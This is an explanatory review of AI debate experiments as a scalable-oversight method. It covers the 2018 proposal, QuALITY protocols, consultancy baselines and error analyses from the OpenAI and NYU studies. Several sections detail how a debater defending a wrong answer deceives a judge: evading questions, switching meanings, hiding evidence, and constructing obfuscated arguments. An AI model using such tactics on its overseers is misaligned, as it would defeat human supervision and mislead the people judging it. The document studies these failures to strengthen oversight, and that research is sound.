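# How judges go wrong in AI debate experiments

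## What the judge does in a debate experiment, and how mistakes are counted

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions the supervisor could not answer alone. Two debaters argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge picks an answer. The debaters are intended to be strong AI systems and the judge a person, but in experiments people have also acted as debaters and language models as judges. The debaters are rewarded only for winning the judge's vote, so debate can favour the truth only through the judge's decisions. If the judge errs in some regular way, the method can favour wrong answers instead.

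### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a limit of ordinary training. People can train a system by showing it what to do or by rating its attempts, but some answers contain flaws too subtle for the rater to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, the first could dispute the objection, and the exchange could continue until it reached something the rater could settle.

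In a debate, two agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements until a human judge names the winner. The game is zero-sum, and the agents improve by playing against copies of themselves. After training, users can skip the debate and take an agent's opening answer. The verdicts therefore matter mostly as a training signal, so a judge who falls for a bad argument trains the agents to make more bad arguments.

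Irving and colleagues compared the judge to the rules of Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can count the score once two champions have finished the game. Arguments in ordinary language have no scoring rule, so a person has to judge them instead. The proposal then depends on what they called the central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated this as an empirical question to be answered separately for each setting.

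"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen wrongly while feeling well informed. The debate should end only when the losing side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

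Irving and colleagues also analysed debate mathematically, replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm. They showed that, with perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory but possibly enormous time. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below a million. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob names that half. They repeat this with the half Bob names, and after about twenty halvings they disagree over a single number, which the judge checks to see if it is prime. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) extended the theory to debaters with limited computing power, and the side arguing for the correct answer still has the higher expected reward.

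Unlike a human judge, the judge in these proofs follows the procedure without error. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, which is grading an argument by whether its conclusion agrees with what one already thinks. They also worried that judges might be unable to follow technical steps or keep a long debate in mind, and that speaking first or second might itself be an advantage. They were much more concerned about debaters lying successfully than about debaters honestly admitting that they could not settle a question.

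### From the proposal to a test on people

A year later, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell asked for experiments on the human side of debate. Language models could not yet hold a real debate, so they suggested using people as both debaters and the judge. They argued that debate would amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. It would help a judge who corrects a bias once somebody points it out, but a judge who welcomes arguments that flatter the bias would do worse than without debate, because skilled debaters would learn to supply those arguments. They suggested, only as an intuition, that there might be a threshold of judging ability below which debate fails, and they did not claim to know which side of it people fall on.

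They also said what a fair test needs. The experimenters must know the right answer, and the wrong one must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, and the length limit must be too short for a complete proof, or one debater could write it out. The judge needs some facts to check, so a coin toss that only the debaters saw would not be a useful topic. Nothing outside the argument, such as a liar's slower typing, should reveal who is lying. Irving and Askell also warned that debaters picked at random might make honesty look like the winning strategy only because none of them had practised lying.

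QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions used in several of the main experiments, comes close to meeting these conditions. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to read whole articles and stories, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and to write questions with four possible answers. Other people then answered the questions with no time limit. A third group had the text for 40 seconds, long enough to skim or search for a keyword, and then five more seconds to choose. The questions that most of these hurried readers got wrong make up the HARD subset, about half of the 6,737 questions. People who read the full text match the official answer 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% on HARD.

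For a debate, researchers keep the official answer and the wrong answer that careful readers named as the most tempting. They usually choose old science-fiction stories so that the judge cannot rely on knowledge of the world. Only the debaters can read the story. The original worry was about systems that think better than their supervisors, and Irving and colleagues themselves proposed using debaters who know more than the judge as a substitute that experimenters could arrange. A judge who does well without seeing the story might still fail against a debater who reasons better than the judge.

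### A session, step by step

The protocol of Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, is a good model of the procedure. The researchers assign one debater the true answer (the correct debater) and the other the false one (the incorrect debater). Then:

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers and states a starting probability for each.
2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. A speech has at most 750 characters, of which 250 may be quotation from the story.
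3. Software highlights the quotations that match the story word for word. These are the verified quotes, and they are the only hard evidence the judge gets.
4. The judge comments or asks questions and revises the probabilities. The debaters answer in turn, and the judge sees neither speech until both are in, because the incorrect debater often takes longer.
5. When the judge decides to stop, the latest probabilities become the verdict.

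One round can uncover at most about 1.8% of an average story. A verified quote does appear in the story, but the next sentence may change its meaning.

The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they place on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they choose to continue the debate. A judge who continues twice and ends with 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.25. If they end with 90% on the wrong answer instead, they score about −3.42, compared with −1 for stopping immediately at 50–50. Judges do best under this rule by reporting their real confidence. The penalty for continuing exists because an unlimited debate would eventually show the judge the whole story, but it also gives the judge a reason to stop early.

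Khan, Hughes and colleagues changed several of these rules in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their debaters are language models, which write simultaneously for exactly three rounds under a word limit. The judge reads a finished transcript in the static version and can comment between rounds in the interactive version. Quotations that fail the software check stay in the text but are labelled as unverified, and the judge is instructed not to trust them.

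Both protocols differ somewhat from the 2018 game because they always require one side to lie. In the 2018 game, agents choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to lie. Michael and colleagues also told their judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. They did not ask judges to punish every exposed lie as harshly as possible, since a debater defending the correct answer can make an honest mistake.

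### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To learn what the second debater contributes, researchers remove that debater and run a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions before choosing. The adviser's answer is correct half of the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the adviser's length limits so that a round of consultancy contains as much text as a round of debate. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly.

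Accuracy in consultancy is the average of the judge's accuracy with correct advisers and with incorrect ones. Averaging the two prevents a gullible judge from appearing skilled. A judge who always believes the adviser scores 100% with correct advisers and 0% with incorrect ones, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing at random. A more careful judge might score 90% and 60%, which averages to 75%. This judge rejects the right answer in 10% of sessions with a correct adviser (false rejection) and accepts a wrong answer in 40% of sessions with an incorrect one (false acceptance). These errors can't be separated in a debate between two answers, because a judge who picks the wrong answer also rejects the right one.

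The even split makes consultancy fair to compare with debate, where the judge also starts from 50–50, but it is a harsh assumption about advisers. If advisers were right 80% of the time and the careful judge behaved as before, accuracy would be 84%. When debate beats consultancy, it beats an adviser who argues for the wrong answer in half the sessions. A comparison with everyday use of a mostly reliable model would be less harsh on the adviser.

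### What the numbers measure

Judge accuracy is the share of sessions in which the judge picks the correct answer. It is compared with two baselines. The naive baseline is the accuracy of judges who see only the question and the answers, and the expert baseline is the accuracy of judges who read the whole text. Khan and colleagues divide debate's gain over the naive baseline by the gap between the two baselines. With a naive baseline of 50%, an expert baseline of 90% and a debate accuracy of 80%, debate has recovered 30 of 40 points, or 75% of the gap. The highest achievable accuracy is seldom 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong official answer. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters how sound the official answers were and put the limit for their question set at about 92.5%, so a few of the mistakes counted in every hundred sessions may be due to flawed questions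 rather than the judge.

Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, 50 with 95% confidence and 50 with 65% confidence. It gets 42 of the first group right, or 84%, which is 11 points below its confidence. It gets 35 of the second group right, or 70%, which is 5 points above. Averaging the sizes of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the verdicts, gives an expected calibration error of 8 points, usually written 0.08. Michael and colleagues compute it this way, with confidence sorted into bins ten points wide. The error doesn't show whether a judge is overconfident or underconfident. This judge is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, and only the overconfidence leads people to act on a wrong verdict with high confidence.

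Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its label or its place on the page. To detect it, Khan and colleagues gave their model judges each transcript twice, swapping answers A and B, along with their arguments, the second time. If the judge picks a different answer the second time, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, and the arguments can't explain the change. For example, a judge might be right both times in 60 of 100 debates, wrong both times in 10, and pick whichever answer is labelled A in the other 30. Its measured accuracy would be 90% if the correct answer were always A, 60% if it were always B, and 75% averaged over both orders. Averaging makes the accuracy figure fair, but the judge's verdict in those 30 debates still depends on the layout.

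The effect of speaking order is harder to isolate. When debaters take turns, the second speaker replies to the first, so the debate would not make sense if their speeches were swapped. Irving and colleagues suggested having the debaters make their statements simultaneously, or running a second debate with the order reversed.

### Whose mistake it was

Either the judge or a debater can cause a wrong verdict. Michael and colleagues, and later Khan and colleagues, read the transcripts of their wrong verdicts and tagged each one with its causes. In a judge's error, the decisive argument or quote was in the transcript, but the judge overlooked it, misread the question, followed a hunch, or stopped before the other side could reply. In a debater's error, the correct debater never produced the decisive passage or left the opponent's best point unanswered. Even an attentive judge cannot fix a debater's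 error, because the judge lacks the debaters' information. The judge can ask for more evidence in a live session, but not when reading a finished transcript. The two kinds of error need different remedies, since training judges does not help when no debater supplied the necessary quote.

It is not always clear whether a mistake is the judge's. Both teams count it as a judge's error when the judge fails to get the key passage from an adviser who is arguing for the wrong answer. This seems harsh, because the judge has never seen the passage and the adviser's task is to keep it hidden. Irving and Askell described a similar case from an informal trial, where a lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the misunderstanding. One could fairly blame the judge, the debater, or the format,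 which kept them from talking. Whoever labels the mistakes also knows the right answer, so a missed clue looks more obvious to them than it did to the judge.

Teams publish these tags as shares of the wrong verdicts, and the shares mislead when two protocols go wrong at different rates. The remedy is a multiplication:

errors of one kind per 100 sessions = share of wrong verdicts with that tag × wrong verdicts per 100 sessions

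In an invented example, judges choose wrongly in 30 of 100 consultancies and 12 of 100 debates, and the researchers label some of these mistakes as inattention.

| | Wrong verdicts per 100 sessions | Share tagged as inattention | Inattention errors per 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| Debate | 12 | 75% | 9 |

Judges are inattentive equally often under both protocols. Inattention makes up a larger share of the errors under debate because debate removed 18 errors of other kinds, so the larger share doesn't mean that debate makes judges careless.

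Because one wrong verdict can carry several tags, the converted figures may add up to more than the total number of errors. The error rate also has to come from the same sessions as the tags. The counts are often small, so a single tag can noticeably change the result. With 25 wrong verdicts, changing one tag moves a share by four percentage points, which is about half an error per 100 sessions when the error rate is 12 per 100.

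## Short debates that did not help human judges, 2019 to 2022

People filled every role in the first debate experiments. A team at OpenAI ran debates about physics puzzles in 2019 and 2020, looking for ways a debater defending a wrong answer could win. In 2022 a group based mainly at New York University measured whether short written arguments made readers more accurate. Neither group found a format that reliably helped judges.

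### Physics debates at OpenAI

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) used questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. Only the debaters understood the physics. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge must say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.

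At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, were to judge the transcripts. The team worried that these workers rushed, so it switched to capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate. These judges still could not reliably identify the right answer, so careless judging was not the whole problem. The team gave up its planned comparisons with baselines and instead aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. It published no error rates, so its reports describe how debaters misled judges but not how often.

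Incorrect debaters' simplest trick was to evade a question by ignoring it, pretending not to understand it, or replying with a new one. In a debate about floating ice, the correct debater asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The incorrect debater understood the question but asked what "varying" meant, then demanded an explanation of something else. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered, and the debaters ended up repeating their best points. Incorrect debaters also did well when they set the terms of the discussion. They divided the problem up in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true, so the correct debater ended up attacking that account instead of presenting their own.

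In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that closer reading would not have solved this. A layperson who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake cannot tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters can, so the team rewrote the rules to use their knowledge. Under the new rules, each debater supports a position with two to four short claims and objects to the other's claims. The next round is about one disputed objection, and the debate narrows in this way until the judge rules on a single small point. A later version deducts points from a debater for choosing where the debate goes next. A correct debater can regain the points by reaching a real mistake, while an incorrect debater who keeps choosing loses more points without finding one.

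Narrower rounds also made it easier to switch between two meanings of a phrase, because the judge saw each claim in very few words and with little context. One debater arguing for the wrong answer claimed that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total amount of displaced water doesn't necessarily. If it includes the air, the displacement does not increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the point under attack, and an opponent with only 250 characters struggled to explain the switch.

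The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim, before the opponent knew which part of the argument would be attacked. If the copy answers that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the correct debater attacks the step from there to the spilling water. If the copy includes the air, the correct debater attacks the claim about displacement. The debater can also show the judge any inconsistent answers. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team suggested bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Barnes and colleagues thought that cross-examination helped in practice, but they gave examples rather than accuracy figures.

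### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), written at the end of the project, describes a failure that none of these rules fixed. An obfuscated argument is a long argument that reaches a false conclusion through a few wrong steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. Suppose the question is whether any smaller number, other than 1, divides it. The correct debater says yes and offers a test that shows divisors exist without finding them, and a proof that the test works. The incorrect debater says no and argues that there is no prime divisor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false. The correct debater cannot say which, because anyone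 who could always answer such questions could find the divisor.

The correct debater doesn't know which half of the range contains a divisor and has to guess, and the incorrect debater then splits the chosen half in two again. When the judge checks a small range at the end, it almost certainly contains no divisor, so the incorrect debater's claim passes the check. By contrast, Bob won the prime-counting game in the 2018 proposal because he could always name the half with the mistake in it.

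The incorrect debater can also make the same complaint, saying that the correct debater's proof contains a mistake but is too long for anyone to find it. The judge then faces two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it contains an error but cannot point to one. Checking individual steps rarely helps the judge, because almost all the steps in the unsound argument are right too. Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular example would make a real debate fail, since the correct debater could probably persuade a judge that mistakes in the proof are much easier to find than divisors. They were more worried about arguments in ordinary language, where the judge has no such clue.

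They also described how to build them. The incorrect debater picks a related statement that has about an even chance of being true, asserts it, and asserts that it implies the false answer. In a strict logical version, exactly one of these two assertions is false. Splitting each assertion again in the same way gives four statements, and ten rounds of splitting give 1,024, but only one is ever false. A judge who checked one statement at random would miss the false one more than 99.9% of the time.

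Barnes and Christiano said they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments could be just as unwieldy. The two they wrote out each had about 30 parts with less than half of the argument expanded, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a small point to side with the correct debater. A commenter suggested that the correct debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was deliberately obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, which makes it hard to justify to a layperson.

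If obfuscated arguments work as described, even a careful judge who follows every step can't tell them from sound ones, so the resulting mistakes are not the judge's fault and better screening or training would not help. But the evidence that they work is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown the problem by experiment. The team had written a number of such arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a practised debater could probably produce more.

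### Arguments about stories that judges could search

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) made the kind of baseline comparison that the OpenAI team had dropped. They hired 14 experienced writers to read stories from QuALITY and argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and included one to three quotes from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The writers did not respond to each other, so a judge saw two separate arguments side by side.

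The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers. They had 90 seconds per question and could scroll through or search the entire story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotes that both writers chose, and some saw the story, the quotes and the arguments. Clicking a quote took the judge to its place in the story. The team used a particular wrong answer because hurried readers had often picked it during QuALITY's construction, because careful readers had usually named it the best of the wrong answers, or for both reasons. The table below splits the accuracies by these reasons.

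| Why the team used the wrong answer | Story only | Story and quotes | Story, quotes and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasons | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers often picked it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers named it the best wrong answer | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Showing judges the quotes raised their accuracy by roughly 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points in every row, though Parrish and colleagues concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect. People arguing for opposite answers had selected the quotes, so part of the debate format did help these judges.

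Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words. Each extra quote raised an answer's share of the choices by 4.2 points. Arguments for correct and incorrect answers did not differ significantly in length, so the preference for longer arguments added noise to judges' choices but did not favour wrong answers in this experiment. It would do more harm if debaters defending incorrect answers learned to write longer arguments.

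Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer could point out the flaws in the other's case. They tested this in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), in which ten writers rebutted the existing arguments. This time they tried out 32 judges and kept the best 16, who had up to five minutes for each judgement and could still see the whole story. The judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, and they could abstain. Under the original payment scheme, judges could expect to earn more by answering than by abstaining if they were at least 60% sure. A stricter scheme raised this threshold to 75%.

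The table below shows the results after the rebuttals. Judges in the comparison group saw the same quotes without the arguments. The last column leaves out abstentions.

| Payment scheme | What judges saw besides the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Quotes | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Original | Quotes and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
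| Stricter | Quotes | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Stricter | Quotes and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

With the original payments, judges who read arguments were wrong about 3 percentage points more often than judges who did not, and more of their mistakes were confident. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and it disappeared under the stricter payment scheme. Rebuttals had little effect, since judges who read arguments with the original payments were right 72.8% of the time before the rebuttals and 72.2% after them. Some judges said in a survey that they avoided abstaining because they disliked looking indecisive. Paying judges to be cautious reduced wrong answers whether or not they had read arguments, so it probably helped them more than the debate did.

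### Why the arguments did not help

The debates may have failed to help because the judges could not use a good argument. In the single-turn experiment, workers who said they read the quotes were more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no such difference. Of the 91 workers who answered the survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, in some cases after finding them misleading. This was sensible because the writers lied half the time, but it meant ignoring the honest arguments too. Still, selecting better judges for the two-turn experiment did not make the debates helpful, and neither experiment varied the judges' ability while keeping everything else the same.

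Poorly written arguments are a less likely cause. Members of the team read four of the stories and rated how close each argument came to the best one they could think of. Arguments for both answers averaged more than 7 out of 10, and most rebuttals addressed the opposing argument. The raters also noticed that some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and that both answers could be defended. A judge who picks the "wrong" answer to such a question has not clearly made a mistake. Parrish and colleagues suspected that these questions made debate especially difficult.

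The arguments may also have been too short to expose a lie. Adding a rebuttal in the two-turn experiment did not help, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, but nobody could answer the rebuttal and the judge could not ask about it. A two-turn limit would have ended the debate in the holiday example at about the point where the judge heard about the passport. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later compared one-turn and two-turn debates directly, with language models as debaters and judges, and found equal accuracy. A single extra turn may therefore matter little, but a longer exchange with questions from the judge might still help.

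The judges' access to the story seems to me the most serious problem with the design.

The experiments measured how much arguments help a judge who can already search the text and look up the best quotes. Judges with only the story were wrong about a third of the time, but reading it was still more trustworthy than weighing two advocates' arguments. In the single-turn experiment, the typical judge took 54 seconds with quotes and 57 seconds with quotes and arguments. Two full-length arguments take well over half a minute to read, so many judges must have skimmed them or spent less time on the story.

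In later experiments at New York University, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges. They also let judges prolong the debate and question the debaters, recruited experienced debaters, and kept only questions on which careful readers had agreed. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, but because all of these changes were made together, the results don't show which of them caused the improvement.

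## People debating people at New York University, 2023

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were on the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. They worked online between February and August 2023. Nobody judged two questions about the same story, and participants learned who they had faced only after filling in a feedback form. Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their decisions, so the scoring rule, which included a penalty for length, affected only their place on a leaderboard.

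All the judges were people, but GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, replaced the human debaters or adviser in some of the 413 sessions.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

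The ten-point difference between the two human settings is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). With this many sessions, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points, and if judges had got one more debate wrong, p would have risen to about 0.06. A later experiment found a similar difference, which makes it less likely that this one was due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessing claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time with debate and 60.0% with consultancy.

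### How an opponent exposes missing evidence

Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer deceived their judges in 40% of their sessions. If the 96 consultancies split evenly between correct and incorrect advisers, judges accepted about 19 wrong answers and rejected about 6 right ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that a set-up like consultancy can induce automation bias, in which people accept an expert system's advice too readily, so debate may have done better partly because consultancy is a weak baseline.

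An adviser defending the wrong answer has to answer the judge's questions while keeping part of the story hidden. The adviser can't refuse to talk, because the judge knows which answer the adviser is defending and would take silence as a sign of lying.

The team published transcripts of one question in all four settings as an illustration. In "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans, and the judge must decide whether he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans or to serve as scapegoats. The second answer is correct. The adviser in the human consultancy argued for the first, repeatedly quoting Pashkov's remark that he favours "any disturbance close to the United States". When the judge asked what an opponent would cite, the adviser mentioned the Cubans' later arrest but called it a tough sell. After eleven speeches the judge chose the wrong answer with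 60% confidence, suspecting that the adviser might be hiding evidence. In the human debate, the debater defending the correct answer quoted the passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge leaned towards the wrong answer after the first round but was 99% confident in the correct one after the third.

A patient judge can sometimes find the missing passage without an opponent's help. In another consultancy, the question was why people become "changelings", humans altered to live on other planets. The incorrect adviser said they mainly gain superhuman powers. The judge noticed gaps between the adviser's quotes and asked for the text in between, which included a remark that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling. After nine speeches, the judge put 90% on the correct answer, that changelings work efficiently and serve shorter prison sentences. Michael and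 colleagues call this outcome atypical. In feedback sessions, they advised judges to ask for the text around a quote, or even for random parts of the story. Incorrect advisers learned to say the story contained no evidence for the other answer.

Judges in debates also saw less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% in human consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it. A consultant has no opponent and must rely on more quotes.

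GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers, so an opponent had less to expose. In its consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. It also used a quarter to a third of its quote allowance, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% in human debates. Later experiments with better language-model debaters tested whether debater skill explains the difference.

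### The error table

Michael and colleagues reported the causes of wrong verdicts in the human sessions as percentages. These appear to be based on 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies, since those totals match the accuracy figures and make every percentage in the table correspond to a whole number of sessions. The table below gives the percentages, the implied counts in brackets, and the errors per 100 sessions.

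| What went wrong | Share of wrong consultancies | Share of wrong debates | Per 100 consultancies | Per 100 debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge overlooked a clear argument for the correct answer | 20% (5) | 38% (9) | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Incorrect side played to the judge's false intuition | 24% (6) | 29% (7) | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% (2) | 25% (6) | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Judge stopped right after switching answers | 4% (1) | 8% (2) | 1.0 | 1.3 |
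| Judge misread the question | 4% (1) | 17% (4) | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 8% (2) | 13% (3) | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% (2) | 8% (2) | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Judge could not get key evidence from an incorrect adviser | 52% (13) | none | 13.5 | 0 |
| Correct side left out important evidence | 20% (5) | 46% (11) | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Correct side lied and the lie came out | 4% (1) | 8% (2) | 1.0 | 1.3 |
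| Correct debater did not answer the opponent | 0% (0) | 21% (5) | 0 | 3.2 |
| Session was hard to follow | 4% (1) | 4% (1) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Question or official answer was faulty | 4% (1) | 13% (3) | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Question hinged on slight differences in meaning | 0% (0) | 8% (2) | 0 | 1.3 |
| Correct answer was only implicit in the story | 8% (2) | 4% (1) | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| All wrong verdicts | (25) | (24) | 26.0 | 15.6 |

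The largest change from consultancy to debate is in errors where the judge could not get key evidence from an incorrect adviser, which fall from 13.5 per 100 sessions to none. That fall is large enough to account for the whole drop in wrong verdicts, about 10 per 100, but part of it comes from how the errors were labelled. The label applies only to consultancy, and when decisive evidence is missing from a debate, the team blames the correct debater for leaving it out. Together, the two kinds of missing evidence account for about 19 errors per 100 consultancies and 7 per 100 debates. An opponent who has read the story often, but not always, finds the passage that an incorrect adviser would hide.

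Judges made between 5 and 6 inattention errors per 100 sessions in both consultancy and debate. A second debater can show the judge the decisive quote, but the judge may still overlook it. Debate may nevertheless have reduced inattention somewhat. Taken literally, the inattention tag requires a clear argument for the correct answer, which half of the consultancies lacked. Judges would then have overlooked such an argument in about 10 of every 100 consultancies that contained one. This estimate assumes that the team applied its definition strictly, and it rests on five sessions.

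Errors from stopping after one round rose from about 2 per 100 sessions in consultancy to 4 in debate. After one round of consultancy, a judge has heard only one side and has good reason to keep asking questions. After one round of debate, the judge has two cases to compare, and one may already look stronger even though neither debater has answered the other.

One judge read a debate about "The Avenger", a story whose narrator, Robert, has killed a man named Peter. The correct debater argued that Robert felt emotional about the killing and quoted a line about a tear on his cheek. The incorrect debater argued that cold logic had completely won Robert over. The judge found the correct debater's case weak, expected nothing useful from another round, and ended the debate with 70% on the wrong answer.

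The length penalty is too small to explain such decisions. For a judge who is 90% confident, a two-point rise in confidence is enough to offset the penalty for another round. Michael and colleagues suspect that the time and effort of judging another round acted as a second penalty. The increase is uncertain because it comes from comparing two consultancies with six debates. The team also tagged only wrong verdicts, so the table does not show how many judges stopped after one round and were right. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) made the study's data public, so others could check.

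The number of last-minute swings hardly differed between the two formats, with one in consultancy and two in debate. These swings cause trouble because the judge adopts a new line of reasoning and ends the session before anyone can criticise it.

Errors from false intuitions fell slightly, from 6.3 to 4.5 per 100 sessions. Judges who have not read a story fill the gaps with what they expect, and an incorrect debater can encourage this. In both human sessions on "The Cool War", the incorrect debater reminded the judge of the Cuban missile crisis, which made a plot against the Americans seem natural. An opponent can correct the impression with a quote, but the judge still has to give up a plausible guess.

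Few judges went wrong because of style. Rhetoric was involved in wrong verdicts in two debates and two consultancies, and superficial signs of honesty in three debates and two consultancies. The debaters wrote short, informal messages and had to support their claims with quotes, which may have limited the effect of polished language.

Some mistakes were more common in debate than in consultancy. Judges misread the question in four debates and one consultancy, but these counts are too small to establish a difference, and there is no obvious reason a second debater would cause this mistake. In five debates, the correct debater failed to answer the opponent, which can't happen in consultancy because there is only one adviser.

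Being caught in a lie hurt the correct side about equally often in both settings. Judges usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie. In a debate about "Stalemate in Space", the correct debater lied about the story and the opponent pointed this out. Much of the debate was then about who had shot one of the characters, although the question was whether one character trusted another. The judge assigned a 99% probability to the wrong answer.

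### Confidence

Judges were best calibrated in human debates. The expected calibration error of their final verdicts was 0.11, compared with 0.17 in human consultancy, 0.16 in GPT-4 debate and 0.17 in GPT-4 consultancy. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in all four settings. In human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

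The scoring rule penalizes this kind of error heavily. A judge who always states 99% but is right 88% of the time averages −0.81 before the length penalty. The same judge would average −0.53 by stating 88%, an improvement large enough to offset the penalty for five more rounds. The judge of "Stalemate in Space" scored about −6.6 on that debate before the length penalty.

The average scores suggest that confident wrong verdicts lowered judges' scores a lot. Excluding the length penalty, judges of human debates averaged about −0.75. They would have averaged −0.63 if they had chosen the same answers but always stated 84% confidence. In human consultancy, judges averaged about −1.04 and would have averaged −0.83 if they had chosen the same answers but always stated 74%. Judges therefore lost more by being too sure of wrong answers than they gained by being sure of right ones. Debate reduced this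 problem but didn't eliminate it, and a user who acted only on the most confident verdicts would still be wrong in about one case in eight.

### Would careful judges remove most errors?

Michael and colleagues argue that many of the mistakes in debate are avoidable. They propose making judges wait at least one extra round before deciding, both after the opening statements and after any change of mind. Stopping too soon in one of these ways contributed to 8 of the 24 debates that judges got wrong. They also point out that two judges were right in all 36 of their human debates. Both belonged to the research team, and one of them guessed that more careful judging could raise accuracy to at least 90%.

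Reaching 90% would mean preventing 9 of the 24 wrong verdicts, the same number the team tagged as inattention. However, the average wrong debate had more than two tags, so removing one cause would not always have produced the right verdict. In 11 of the 24, the correct debater left out important evidence, which careful reading could not have supplied. A careful judge could have asked for more evidence, but might not have known what to ask for.

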